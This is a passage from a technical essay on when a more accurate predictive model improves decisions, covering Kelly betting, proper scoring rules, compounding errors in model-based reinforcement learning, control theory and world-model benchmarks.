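Usually an organism with the wrong form still leaves some offspring, but fewer. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the mutual information is then an upper limit on how much the cue can add to growth. In one of their examples, the first form leaves 5 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while the second leaves 1 in a wet year and 3 in a dry year. If wet and dry years are equally common, a perfect cue carries 1 bit but adds only 0.65 bits of growth. A cue that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits and adds the full 0.12 bits of growth.

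The reason is that each form bets partly on both kinds of year. The first affects growth as if it staked 5/7 on a wet year and 2/7 on a dry one, and the second as if it staked 1/7 and 6/7. By mixing the two, a lineage can stake anything from 1/7 to 5/7 on a wet year. That range includes the ideal stakes after the 70% cue (0.7 or 0.3) but not those after the perfect cue (1 or 0).

A cue reaches the limit when the lineage can make the ideal bet both without the cue and after every reading of it. If 90% of years were wet instead, a cue that was right 60% of the time would carry about 0.01 bits but would not raise the growth rate, because every organism should take the first form whatever the cue.

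The limit also assumes that all members of the population receive the same cue. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) showed that a signal each organism senses for itself increases growth, on average, by more than its mutual information. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, the wrong form is fatal, and each organism's own signal is right 80% of the time. If every organism follows its signal, 80% survive each year instead of 50%, which adds 0.68 bits of growth, although the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If the whole population shared one signal, it would have to hedge against the years when the signal was wrong for everyone, and would gain only 0.28 bits.

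### Why the link is loose elsewhere

Kelly's link between predictive accuracy and growth is exact. When outcome s happens, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth changes by log b(s) − log r(s). The odds fix log r(s), and log b(s) is minus the log loss of b as a prediction, so reducing the average log loss by one bit adds one bit of growth per bet. A gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome has an infinite log loss and loses all their money.

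Most decisions have a different payoff. Even in a model where growth always rises with information, the growth gained per bit can vary. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* models organisms that switch between two forms in an environment that switches between two states. In its symmetric case, a population that matches the environment 80% of the time has 0.28 of the possible 1 bit of information but gets 60% of the possible gain in fitness.

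In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish wanted to compare forecasters by their record. His theorem shows what a better score guarantees when the scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting their actual beliefs. Two proper scoring rules are log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

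Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) explains the theorem with a choice about an umbrella. With the payoffs used earlier, carrying one is better when the probability of rain is above 0.25. Someone caught in the rain without it loses 0.75 compared with the better choice, and someone who carries it on a dry day loses 0.25. More generally, when the better of two acts depends on whether an event's probability is above a threshold q, someone who chooses the worse act loses 1 − q times the stakes if the event happens and q times the stakes if it doesn't.

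Now suppose a person doesn't know which such choices they will face. Let m(q) be the weight of choices with threshold q, meaning how likely they are multiplied by how much is at stake. A belief x then has an expected loss of

- ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from x to 1, if the event happens, and
- ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to x, if it does not.

Schervish proved that these losses always form a proper scoring rule and that, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from some choice of weights. Equal weights give the Brier score, up to a constant. The weights 1/(q(1 − q)) give log loss, so it weights a choice with a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one with a threshold of 50%.

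A better score therefore means better average results over one particular mixture of decisions, but the results for any single decision in it can be worse. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. One forecaster always gives a 26% chance of rain and another always gives 5%. The first has the better log loss and Brier score. But someone with the umbrella payoffs who trusts the first forecaster carries an umbrella every day and averages 0.75, while someone who trusts the second never carries one and averages 0.80.

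Levinstein concludes that people should choose a scoring rule according to the decisions they expect to face. Log loss partly suits a homeowner deciding about fire insurance, because a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire justify very different premiums. But it also penalises confusing one in a million with one in ten million, which would hardly ever change the homeowner's decision. His version of the argument assumes that neither the person's acts nor their beliefs affect whether the event happens.

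### Measuring which information a system uses

So far, someone has had to specify the payoffs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to define useful information for any physical system without first assigning it a goal. They judge success by the system's continued existence. They usually measure this "viability" as the negative entropy of the system's state, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take.

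Their method is to scramble the correlations between a system and its environment, let both continue, and measure how much viability the system loses. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many are still intact after a year. Hurricanes moved to a different patch of warm ocean also behave much as before. But birds that have hidden food for the winter can't find it if someone moves them to another forest, so more of them die. The loss can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better with its information scrambled.

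Partial scrambling shows which information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability, and call what remains semantic information. In their simulation, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That is 2.32 bits of information. But the agent can eat any food within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three central places, and only 1.37 bits are semantic.

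Later simulations found similar surpluses. In *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), a foraging agent could lose information down to a threshold without becoming less viable, but each further bit lost reduced its viability. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) found that a simulated bacterium could gather more information than it needed to survive.

Here, the amount of viability lost per bit of information can vary. Scrambling everything the five-place agent knows lowers its viability by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information, because an agent that misses its food enters a high-entropy "death" state.

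The comparison also differs from Kelly's, which is between a gambler who has a wire and one who knows they have none and bets accordingly. Scrambling gives the system false information without changing how the system acts on it. A gambler with a perfect wire stakes everything, so if someone secretly mixed up the messages, the gambler would soon be broke, even though by Kelly's measure the wire added 1 bit a round to the growth rate. Scrambling therefore measures how much the system, as currently built, depends on its information, which may be far more than the information adds to the best result the system could achieve.

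The scientist also still makes several choices, including the system's boundary, the timescale and the measure of viability. Negative entropy is a crude measure of viability, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. Information that serves a goal other than survival doesn't count unless it also affects survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately set aside whether the system has an internal model, so a bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient can have plenty of semantic information without predicting anything.

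## How model errors build up over many steps

When a plan has many steps, the prediction for one step is the starting point for the next, so a mistake can carry forward. Kelly's gamblers don't have this problem, because misjudging one baseball game doesn't affect the odds of the next. But a navigator in fog who misjudges the current will plot the next hour's course from a position the ship never reached. AI researchers call a chain of such predictions a rollout. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) explains that small errors can spread through a rollout because the model takes its own predicted states as inputs.

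How fast model errors grow depends on whether the environment shrinks or stretches differences between states. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most 1 cm, and any two nearby states are at most L times as far apart one step later. After H steps, the error is at most 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) cm. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a marble settling into a bowl, the error never exceeds 10 cm. After 50 steps, the error can reach 50 cm if L is 1, and 11.6 metres if L is 1.1, as for a marble rolling off a dome. For L greater than 1, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that the error can grow roughly like εL^H/(L − 1), where ε is the largest one-step error.

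### From prediction error to lost reward

The simulation lemma limits how much reward an agent can lose from a given prediction error. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), while studying agents that learn a model of an unknown Markov decision process from experience. They showed that the accuracy the model needs before the agent can rely on it grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Lobel and Parr give a simpler version that is now common.

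Let every reward be between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps in the future count for g^t times its value, where the discount g is less than 1. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − g), which is 10 if g is 0.9 and 100 if g is 0.99. This is also roughly the number of steps that matter.

The model's error for a given state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between its probability and the true probability of each possible next state. Let e, the total transition error, be the largest such sum for any state and action. If a boat has a 1% chance of sinking and the model predicts 1.5%, the sum is 0.01, because the model's probabilities of sinking and staying afloat are each off by 0.005.

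Now take one fixed policy, and let D be the largest gap between its value in the model and its true value, from any starting state. Part of the gap arises because the model puts up to e/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − g), so this adds at most g·e/(2(1 − g)). The rest arises because the model may misjudge the value of the next state itself, by at most D, which adds at most gD. Therefore

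D ≤ g·e/(2(1 − g)) + gD, which gives D ≤ g·e/(2(1 − g)²).

A planner chooses the policy that looks best in the model. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by D and overvalue the chosen one by D, so the regret can be as large as 2D:

regret ≤ g·e/(1 − g)².

(Some authors define the transition error as half the sum used here, which doubles the constant in the bound.)

If e is 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when g is 0.9. When g is 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because over a longer horizon the model has more chances to be wrong, and each mistake can affect more of the later rewards.

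Some of this pessimism comes from the derivation. As Lobel and Parr point out, it lets the model misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100%. They instead track how much probability the model and reality still place on the same states, which after t steps is at least (1 − e/2)^t. The gap for a single policy is then at most

1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e/2)).

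Doubling this gives a regret of at most 0.86 out of 10 for g = 0.9 and 66 out of 100 for g = 0.99. Lobel and Parr also construct a case in which the gap for a single policy equals its bound, so that bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from what the model is trained to get right.

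An agent can lose a large part of its reward this way. For example, a fisherman earns 1 for every day his boat is afloat, with g = 0.99, and has to choose between two boats. Boat A never sinks, but his model gives it a 0.5% chance of sinking each day. Boat B has a 0.99% chance, but his model puts it at 0.49%. The total transition error is 0.01 for each boat. He chooses boat B, which is worth 50.5, although boat A is worth 100. With g = 0.9, he loses only 0.82 out of 10 by making the same mistake.

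In this example, the errors favour the wrong boat and sinking is permanent. Most mistakes are easier to recover from. If a salvage crew had an even chance each day of returning a sunk boat to service by the next day, the fisherman would lose only 1.9 out of 100 by choosing boat B. The bound is also no tighter when the errors have no effect on the goal.

### When small errors cost only their square

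An agent can continually recover from its mistakes by using feedback, which means choosing actions based on the measured error in the variable it controls. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied feedback controllers that use certainty equivalence, meaning that they act as if their estimated model were exactly true. The systems had linear dynamics and a penalty based on the squares of the deviations and the control effort. Once the model's error is small enough, the extra penalty from using the estimated model instead of the true one grows only with the square of that error.

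The simplest case has one variable x, such as a boat's distance from its intended course. At each step, the controller measures x and applies a correction u. The next value is

x′ = a·x + u + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1, and each step costs x² + u². Let the true value of a be 1, so that a deviation persists until something corrects it. The best policy is u = −kx, which removes a fixed share k of any deviation when a is 1. To find k, the controller solves P² − a²P − 1 = 0 for the positive value of P, using the model's value of a, and sets k = aP/(1 + P). The average cost in the real system is then (1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²).

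| Model's value of a | Share corrected, k | Average cost per step | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.618 | 1.618 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 1.639 | 1.3% |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 1.702 | 5.2% |

Doubling a small model error quadruples the extra cost because the graph of cost against k is a smooth curve that is flat at its lowest point. The error in a moves k away from that point by a proportional amount, and the cost rises with the square of that distance.

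The model with a = 1.1 would still make very poor long-range forecasts. It predicts that an uncorrected deviation of 1 will grow to 6.7 in 20 steps, when it would actually stay at 1 on average. But the controller measures x again after every step and removes 70% of the deviation it finds, so the effect of an earlier mistake shrinks by more than two-thirds each time.

Because the extra cost grows with the square of the model's error, it also falls faster than the error as data increases. The error in an estimated model typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Four times as much data then halves the error and reduces the extra cost to a quarter.

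All of this holds only if the error is small enough. If a were 0 in the example's model, meaning that deviations disappear by themselves, the controller would never correct anything and x would drift without limit. If a were above about 2.35 in the model, each correction would be more than twice the deviation, so the boat would swing ever farther from side to side.

Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence, which acts as if the model were true, with a more cautious controller that Dean and colleagues designed to withstand model errors. The cautious controller's guaranteed limit on performance loss is proportional to the model error rather than to its square, as it is for certainty equivalence, but the guarantee holds for larger errors. Certainty equivalence is therefore the better method when the model is good, but the cautious controller can be preferable when the model is mediocre.

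### An optimal controller that a tiny error can break

John Doyle's 1978 paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that when controllers can't measure the whole state, there is no amount of model error, however small, that every optimal controller can withstand. A 2017 blog post, *no gain margins lqg*, works through his counterexample.

The system has two variables. The first changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ and the second at the rate x₂ + u, where u is the controller's push. Random disturbances affect both. Without control, deviations grow exponentially, like the tilt of a pencil starting to fall from its point. The controller gets only a noisy measurement of x₁. It estimates x₂ with a model that includes the effects of its own pushes, then acts as if its estimates were correct. If the model is exactly right, this is the best possible controller by the chosen performance measure.

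Now let the real pushes be m times as strong as the model assumes. The system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

Here d measures how strongly the controller revises its estimates after a measurement, and f how strongly it acts on those estimates. Both are always greater than 4, so even with the gentlest settings, the controller fails if the pushes are 6.25% stronger than in the model.

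d and f are larger if the designer expects strong disturbances and cares much more about deviations than about effort. If both are 10,000, the system becomes unstable when the pushes are one part in a million too strong. This design is extreme, since it penalizes deviations about 100 million times as heavily as effort.

If the controller could measure both variables directly, the system would remain stable with the same f even if the pushes were 2,500 times weaker than the model assumed, or stronger by any amount. The system is fragile because the controller has to estimate x₂. If a push is stronger than the model assumes, the estimate is wrong, the controller bases its next push on that estimate, and a large d and f amplify the mismatch.

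However, direct measurement doesn't protect against every kind of model error. Holmberg's *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* discusses an example by Zhang and Fu in which a controller that measures the whole state can tolerate only an arbitrarily small change in the system it controls.

Mania and colleagues prove that when a controller sees only part of the state, the extra cost also grows with the square of the error, provided the error is small enough. This is consistent with Doyle's result because how small the error must be depends on the system. Each of Doyle's stable systems can withstand some error, but for any error, however small, some choice of d and f gives a system that the error would make unstable.

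Whether a model error is dangerous therefore depends on more than its size. In the boat example, the controller measures the whole effect of its last mistake at each step, and k could rise from 0.6 to nearly 2 before the system became unstable. Doyle's controller measures only part of the effect and uses the faulty model to infer the rest, and with large d and f it operates very close to instability. To find out which case applies, an engineer has to check how wrong each part of the model could be before the real system would become unstable.

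### How accuracy decides how far ahead to plan

An agent with a poor model can also reduce the damage by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this on 1,000 random Markov decision processes. They estimated a model of each by sampling every action in every state 2, 5, 10 or 20 times. They then planned with various discounts, but always judged the results with a discount of 0.99.

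As the planning discount rose, the chosen policies kept looking better in the estimated models, but in the real environments they improved at first and then got worse. The best planning discount was higher when the models were based on more data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small sample as if they were real. If the planning discount is 0, only immediate rewards count, so the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are (unless two actions tie). With a discount close to 1, many more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best in this way. When more policies could be best, an inaccurate model is more likely to make a bad one look best.

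They also prove a bound on regret that adds the cost of being short-sighted to the cost of model error. Write h for the planning horizon 1/(1 − g), where g is now the planning discount. With results judged at 0.99, the cost of short-sightedness is at most 100 − h. The simulation lemma limits the cost of model error to e·h(h − 1). Their sum is

100 − h + e·h(h − 1),

which is smallest when h = (1 + e)/(2e), or about half of 1/e. If e is 0.1, the best horizon by this calculation is 5 or 6 steps. It is about 50 steps if e is 0.01, and the full 100 if e is below 0.005. Halving the model's error thus roughly doubles how far ahead it is worth planning. The calculation minimises a worst-case bound, so the best horizon in a particular environment could be quite different.

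*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), by Janner and colleagues, applied a similar idea to agents that learn from imagined experience. Their agent started its rollouts from states it had actually visited and stopped them after a few steps, so errors had little time to build up. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, Janner and colleagues derived a bound in which the gap between imagined and real returns grows linearly with both rollout length and one-step error.

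A single horizon may also be wrong for much of the environment, because most models are more accurate in some places than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varied the horizon from state to state, according to how much error would accumulate nearby. In its experiments, agents learned more efficiently this way than with the comparison methods.

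### Long rollouts in newer models

More recent work suggests that a better model can make long rollouts useful again. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained a robot's policy on imagined experience, and longer rollouts produced better policies at all the lengths tested. The paper suggests this is because a longer rollout is more likely to reach a success that the policy can learn from, as long as the errors remain acceptable.

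The same paper compared its model with one built in the style of an earlier system, LeWorldModel. The two models made fairly similar predictions early on, but by step 100 the LeWorldModel-style model's were severely corrupted in all three long tasks shown. This was a visual comparison of a few examples, so it is only weak evidence about how much further ahead the newer model can predict.

Another approach is to predict in fewer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used recordings of robots to compare a model that predicts in short steps with one that predicts over longer intervals. For predictions at least 1.5 seconds ahead, one long step was more accurate than a chain of short ones. *Parallel Predictive World Models* predicts the whole sequence of future states at once from the recent past and the planned actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026)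 reviews several such remedies and concludes that they help but none eliminates the problem.

The same review argues that developers should aim to keep errors limited over the whole planning horizon, not just over one step. A small experiment shows how much these two aims can differ. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a task in which a dot must move around two rooms connected by a door. The least accurate version had about seven times the one-step error of the most accurate.

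For goals 25 frames away, the more accurate versions succeeded more often, and the best reached 94% of its goals. For goals 100 frames away, which came with a larger budget of steps, the least accurate version succeeded most often. It reached 80% of the goals, while the two more accurate versions reached only 14% and 26% and finished farther from the goal, on average, than a policy that moved at random.

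Singh tested one simple task with a single training run per version, so the result doesn't show that less accurate models generally plan better. The success rates also depended heavily on how the goals were constructed. When Singh changed only that, one version's success rate fell from 84% to 8% on the same 50 episodes. But the result is still a counterexample to the assumption that the model with the lowest one-step error will be best for long plans.

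## Which errors matter for a given goal

An agent can get worse results from a model with a lower average error, even when it plans only one step ahead, because the average includes errors that don't affect the goal. Suppose a machine produces ten independent bits each day, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent earns 1 if it correctly predicts the tenth bit and nothing otherwise. Model A uses readings from the machine to predict the first nine bits with certainty, but gives each value of the tenth a probability of 0.5. Model B predicts the tenth bit with certainty, but gives each value of the other nine a probability of 0.5.

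| Model | Log loss on the first nine bits | Log loss on the tenth bit | Total | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.5 for every bit) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Model A removes nine of the ten bits of uncertainty and Model B removes only one, but an agent using Model A does no better than guessing, while an agent using Model B always wins.

A low enough total log loss would guarantee that the agent usually succeeds. Whenever an agent that follows its model gets the tenth bit wrong, the model gave the true value a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least 1 bit of loss. If the total loss averages 0.1 bits, the agent can therefore be wrong on at most one day in ten. But this guarantee is useless when the model also has to predict many irrelevant bits. If there are 1,000 of them and the model loses 0.01 bits on each, its total loss is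 at least 10 bits, however well it predicts the bit that matters.

Training a model to minimise log loss can even favour the irrelevant bits. Suppose the tenth bit indicates a fire and is 1 on only 1% of days, which gives it an entropy of 0.08 bits. A learner without enough memory to predict every bit would reduce its log loss about twelve times as much by learning to predict one irrelevant coin flip as by learning to predict fires.

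### How often accuracy and reward come apart

AI researchers call this problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict accurately while the agent's goal is reward. Others had noticed it before, but Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure it systematically, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

They used two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright, and in half cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, gave each model to a planner for ten trials, and compared the average reward with the log-likelihood of the model's one-step predictions. Log-likelihood is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The correlation depended on which data they used:

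| Data | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cartpole, models that were more accurate on the expert's data tended to produce higher reward, but accuracy over the whole range of states had almost no relation to reward. A cart that balances its pole well never visits most of those states. The pattern was less clear in half cheetah, where the correlation between accuracy and reward was close to zero even on the expert's data. The models there fell into two clusters, which Lambert and colleagues connect with an early failure from which the cheetah can't recover.

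"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" also tested directly whether a model could become less useful without becoming less accurate. The experiment started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of 180, and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Only the last layer of the network was adjusted, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models led to similar plans, except for a peak around the 25th step. This shows that a model that earns much less reward can be very close to a good one and have about the same likelihood. But ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so the correlations between likelihood and reward are a better guide to how often the problem occurs in practice.

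Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the expert's route, which improved performance when data sets were small. But this method requires knowing a good route in advance, and models trained only on states very close to that route did worse, because the planner's random variations took the cart away from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies that followed.

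An inaccurate model can also serve an agent well. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues observe in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may behave in ways that never expose its model's errors.

### Testing world models by what agents achieve with them

Many newer world models generate video of what an agent would see after an action. People can easily judge whether such a video looks good, but a convincing video may show the wrong consequence. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested video and image generators in a closed loop, where each action changes what the agent sees next. The agent proposed several plans, the world model generated the views each plan would lead to, and the agent acted on the plan with the best predicted results, then planned again.

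In the main comparison, the agent was a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Its results with and without a world model were as follows:

| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
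| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The difference for the robot arm was only four attempts out of 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between a gripper and an object is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. The gain also depended on the agent. A simple rule-based navigator found the right place in 2.1% of trials without a world model and in 22.9% with one.

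Zhang and colleagues found that world models that produced attractive images did not reliably produce the most successful agents. Success in recognising objects was more closely related to what they call controllability, which they measured by comparing each generated view with the view the agent would really have had. Controllability is therefore a form of predictive accuracy, so the result is evidence that accurately predicting the effects of actions helps, and that a world model should not be judged by how attractive its images are.

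Further training on pairs of actions and observations usually improved results. For example, it raised the navigation success of an agent using Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, from 38.2% to 45.1%. An agent using a generator with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 43.1% after such training, more than the agent using Wan2.1 had achieved without it. But the best result in object recognition came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that took text instructions and had no extra training, so other things matter besides fine control over actions.

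The same world model was also more useful when the agent ran more simulations with it. When the average rose from 3 to 11 simulations per episode, success in recognising objects with the small generator rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

In a broader comparison, *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 world models on 16 measures of video quality, then used them to plan robot actions, generate training data and evaluate other policies. Models with high visual quality did not necessarily perform well in these roles.

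Measures closer to the model's predictions can also be misleading. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared unaltered models with models whose predicted responses had been deliberately weakened or strengthened. The models compared had about the same error over five steps, but an unaltered model succeeded more often than a weakened one on two tasks and less often on a third. This complements Singh's finding that the least accurate of three models planned best over long distances. Singh's models also differed in how much of the past they took as input, which could explain their results instead of accuracy.

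Some tests done without acting predict success. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) calculated a "plannable range" for each task from recorded data. The paper predicted success rates of at least 95% where this range was positive and at most 30% where it was zero, and these predictions were right for seven of eight further tasks. The range can only be used to compare planners that score predicted outcomes in the same way. An improvement on such a test may bring no clear benefit. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), more varied training actions improved an offline score on three tasks, but the changes in actual success were too uncertain to show whether planning had improved.

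A world model trained on data with few failures may predict success for robot policies that would really fail. This systematic error matters especially when engineers use the model to decide which policy to deploy. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that adding failures to the training data raised the correlation between simulated and real success rates only from 0.93 to 0.95. But for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the fitted prediction fell from 26% to 19%. The correction would have helped engineers little if they only wanted to rank the policies, but it could have helped much more if they were deciding whether a policy was good enough to use.

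The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks still don't isolate the benefit of prediction. It calls for comparing a policy that plans with a world model to a matched policy that acts directly, running both in the same closed loop and reporting results separately for each ability. *World-in-World* comes close to this, but its agents also used more computation per decision when they had a world model, so some of their gains may come from the extra computation.

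### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent with a world model can fail even when its predictions are accurate. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that success also requires exploration, a suitable reward and a good search over plans. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) separated prediction errors from other causes of failure by giving agents an error-free simulator.

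They tested nine vision-language models on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck for good. At each step, an agent could either act or try the action in an exact copy of the environment. Average success fell for six of the nine models when they had this option, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Five of them show the range:

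| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with it | Share of cases in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |

The averages combine some very different results. On the frozen lake, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 61% to 45%. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success was lower on every task than without the simulator. They classified the failures with help from GPT-4o and found that agents often repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulated results.

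Good's theorem implies that free, accurate information can't make an ideal agent do worse on average. The fault here therefore lay mainly in how the agents used the simulator. But the information wasn't entirely free, because each simulated action in Qian and colleagues' procedure used up one of a limited number of steps. Some agents may have run out of steps because they used them on simulation instead of acting.

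Qian and colleagues also let the agents consult Wan2.1 while answering questions about images. Accuracy barely changed, and replacing Wan2.1 with a stronger generator changed it by at most one percentage point for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They take this as a sign that the simulator's quality wasn't the main problem. This is weak evidence, because in the main test GPT-5 never used the simulator on these questions and GPT-5-mini used it on only about 1% of them.

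Training might correct some of these failures. After Qian and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on 531 successful examples of using a simulator, its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 45% to 48%. But it did no better on image questions unlike those in its training data. Models newer than GPT-5 may also use simulators better.

### When different models are interchangeable

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines exactly which errors an agent can ignore when pursuing a goal, for agents that plan by repeatedly updating the estimated value of each state.

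A value function v assigns a number to every state. For a given policy, one update replaces the value of state s with the average of

r + g·v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and g is the discount. The average is over the actions the policy might choose and the next states the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updated value in every state, for every policy and value function in those sets.

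Suppose a current carries a drifting boat to a northern or a southern harbour with equal probability, but never to the harbour between them. A fisherman can sell his catch for 10 in the north, 5 in the middle and nothing in the south. His model predicts the boat will always drift to the middle harbour. This model is wrong every time and has an infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to what happens. But drifting is worth 5 on average both in the model and in reality. If he could earn 4 by rowing home instead, he would correctly choose to drift.

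Many other models would serve him equally well. Each model assigns probabilities N, M and S, which add up to 1, to reaching the northern, middle and southern harbours. A model gives the right value for drifting if 10N + 5M = 5, which is true whenever N and S are equal, however probable the middle harbour is.

Now suppose he falls ill, and the only doctor is in the south. Reaching the doctor is worth 4, so drifting is worth 2. A model gives this value only if S is 0.5. Only the true model suits both goals, because N must also be 0.5 and M must be zero.

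With n possible next states, the probabilities for one action in one state contain n − 1 independent numbers. Each value function that the model must handle adds an equation, which reduces that count by one unless it follows from the other equations. With ten possible next states, nine value functions with independent equations are enough to determine the true probabilities.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can only shrink as the sets of policies and value functions grow. If the sets include all policies and value functions, only a perfect model remains. The policies matter because a model can predict anything about an action that no policy in the set takes and still be equivalent. Once the policies cover every action, each new value function constrains the model's predictions for every action.

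A single goal can require a model to handle more than one value function. Planning starts with an estimate of the values and changes it with every update, so the model has to give correct updates for each estimate along the way. The fisherman's model would have to handle more value functions if selling his catch were one step in a longer plan.

An agent that can't represent the true model may do best with one designed for its goals. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can produce an unsuitable model even when the learner could have represented a value-equivalent one. They also compared maximum-likelihood training with training for value equivalence, using models of restricted complexity, on three tasks: moving between four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when the restriction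 was tight.

They suggest that the same principle lies behind several successful programs, including MuZero, which learned to play board games and video games. Its model predicts rewards, values and promising moves without having to reproduce the next screen.

### What a specialised model costs when the goal changes

The middle-harbour model's inaccuracy harms the fisherman who uses it as soon as he needs the doctor. The model predicts that drifting will never take him south, so he considers drifting worthless. If a nurse at home can give him treatment worth 1, he rows home and loses 1 compared with drifting. His years of correct decisions about selling fish would not have revealed the error.

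Lambert and colleagues found a similar effect in cartpole. They trained models while the cart's target was the middle of the track, then moved the target without retraining. The planner still did well when the new target was close to the old one, but did worse as the distance grew and the cart entered parts of the track with little training data.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) therefore treats objective mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has one task, but critical when the environment can change. In the harbour example, a true model would have been useful for any goal, while a specialised one might have needed less data or memory but would have left the fisherman to learn about the current again when he fell ill. So how much accuracy is worth the extra data or memory depends partly on how likely the goal is to change.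 Later theorems use the same idea in reverse, allowing us to infer a model's accuracy from an agent's success at many goals.

### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

Natural selection rewards accurate senses only insofar as they help an animal survive and reproduce. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) argues that selection will usually favour perceptions tuned to fitness over accurate ones.

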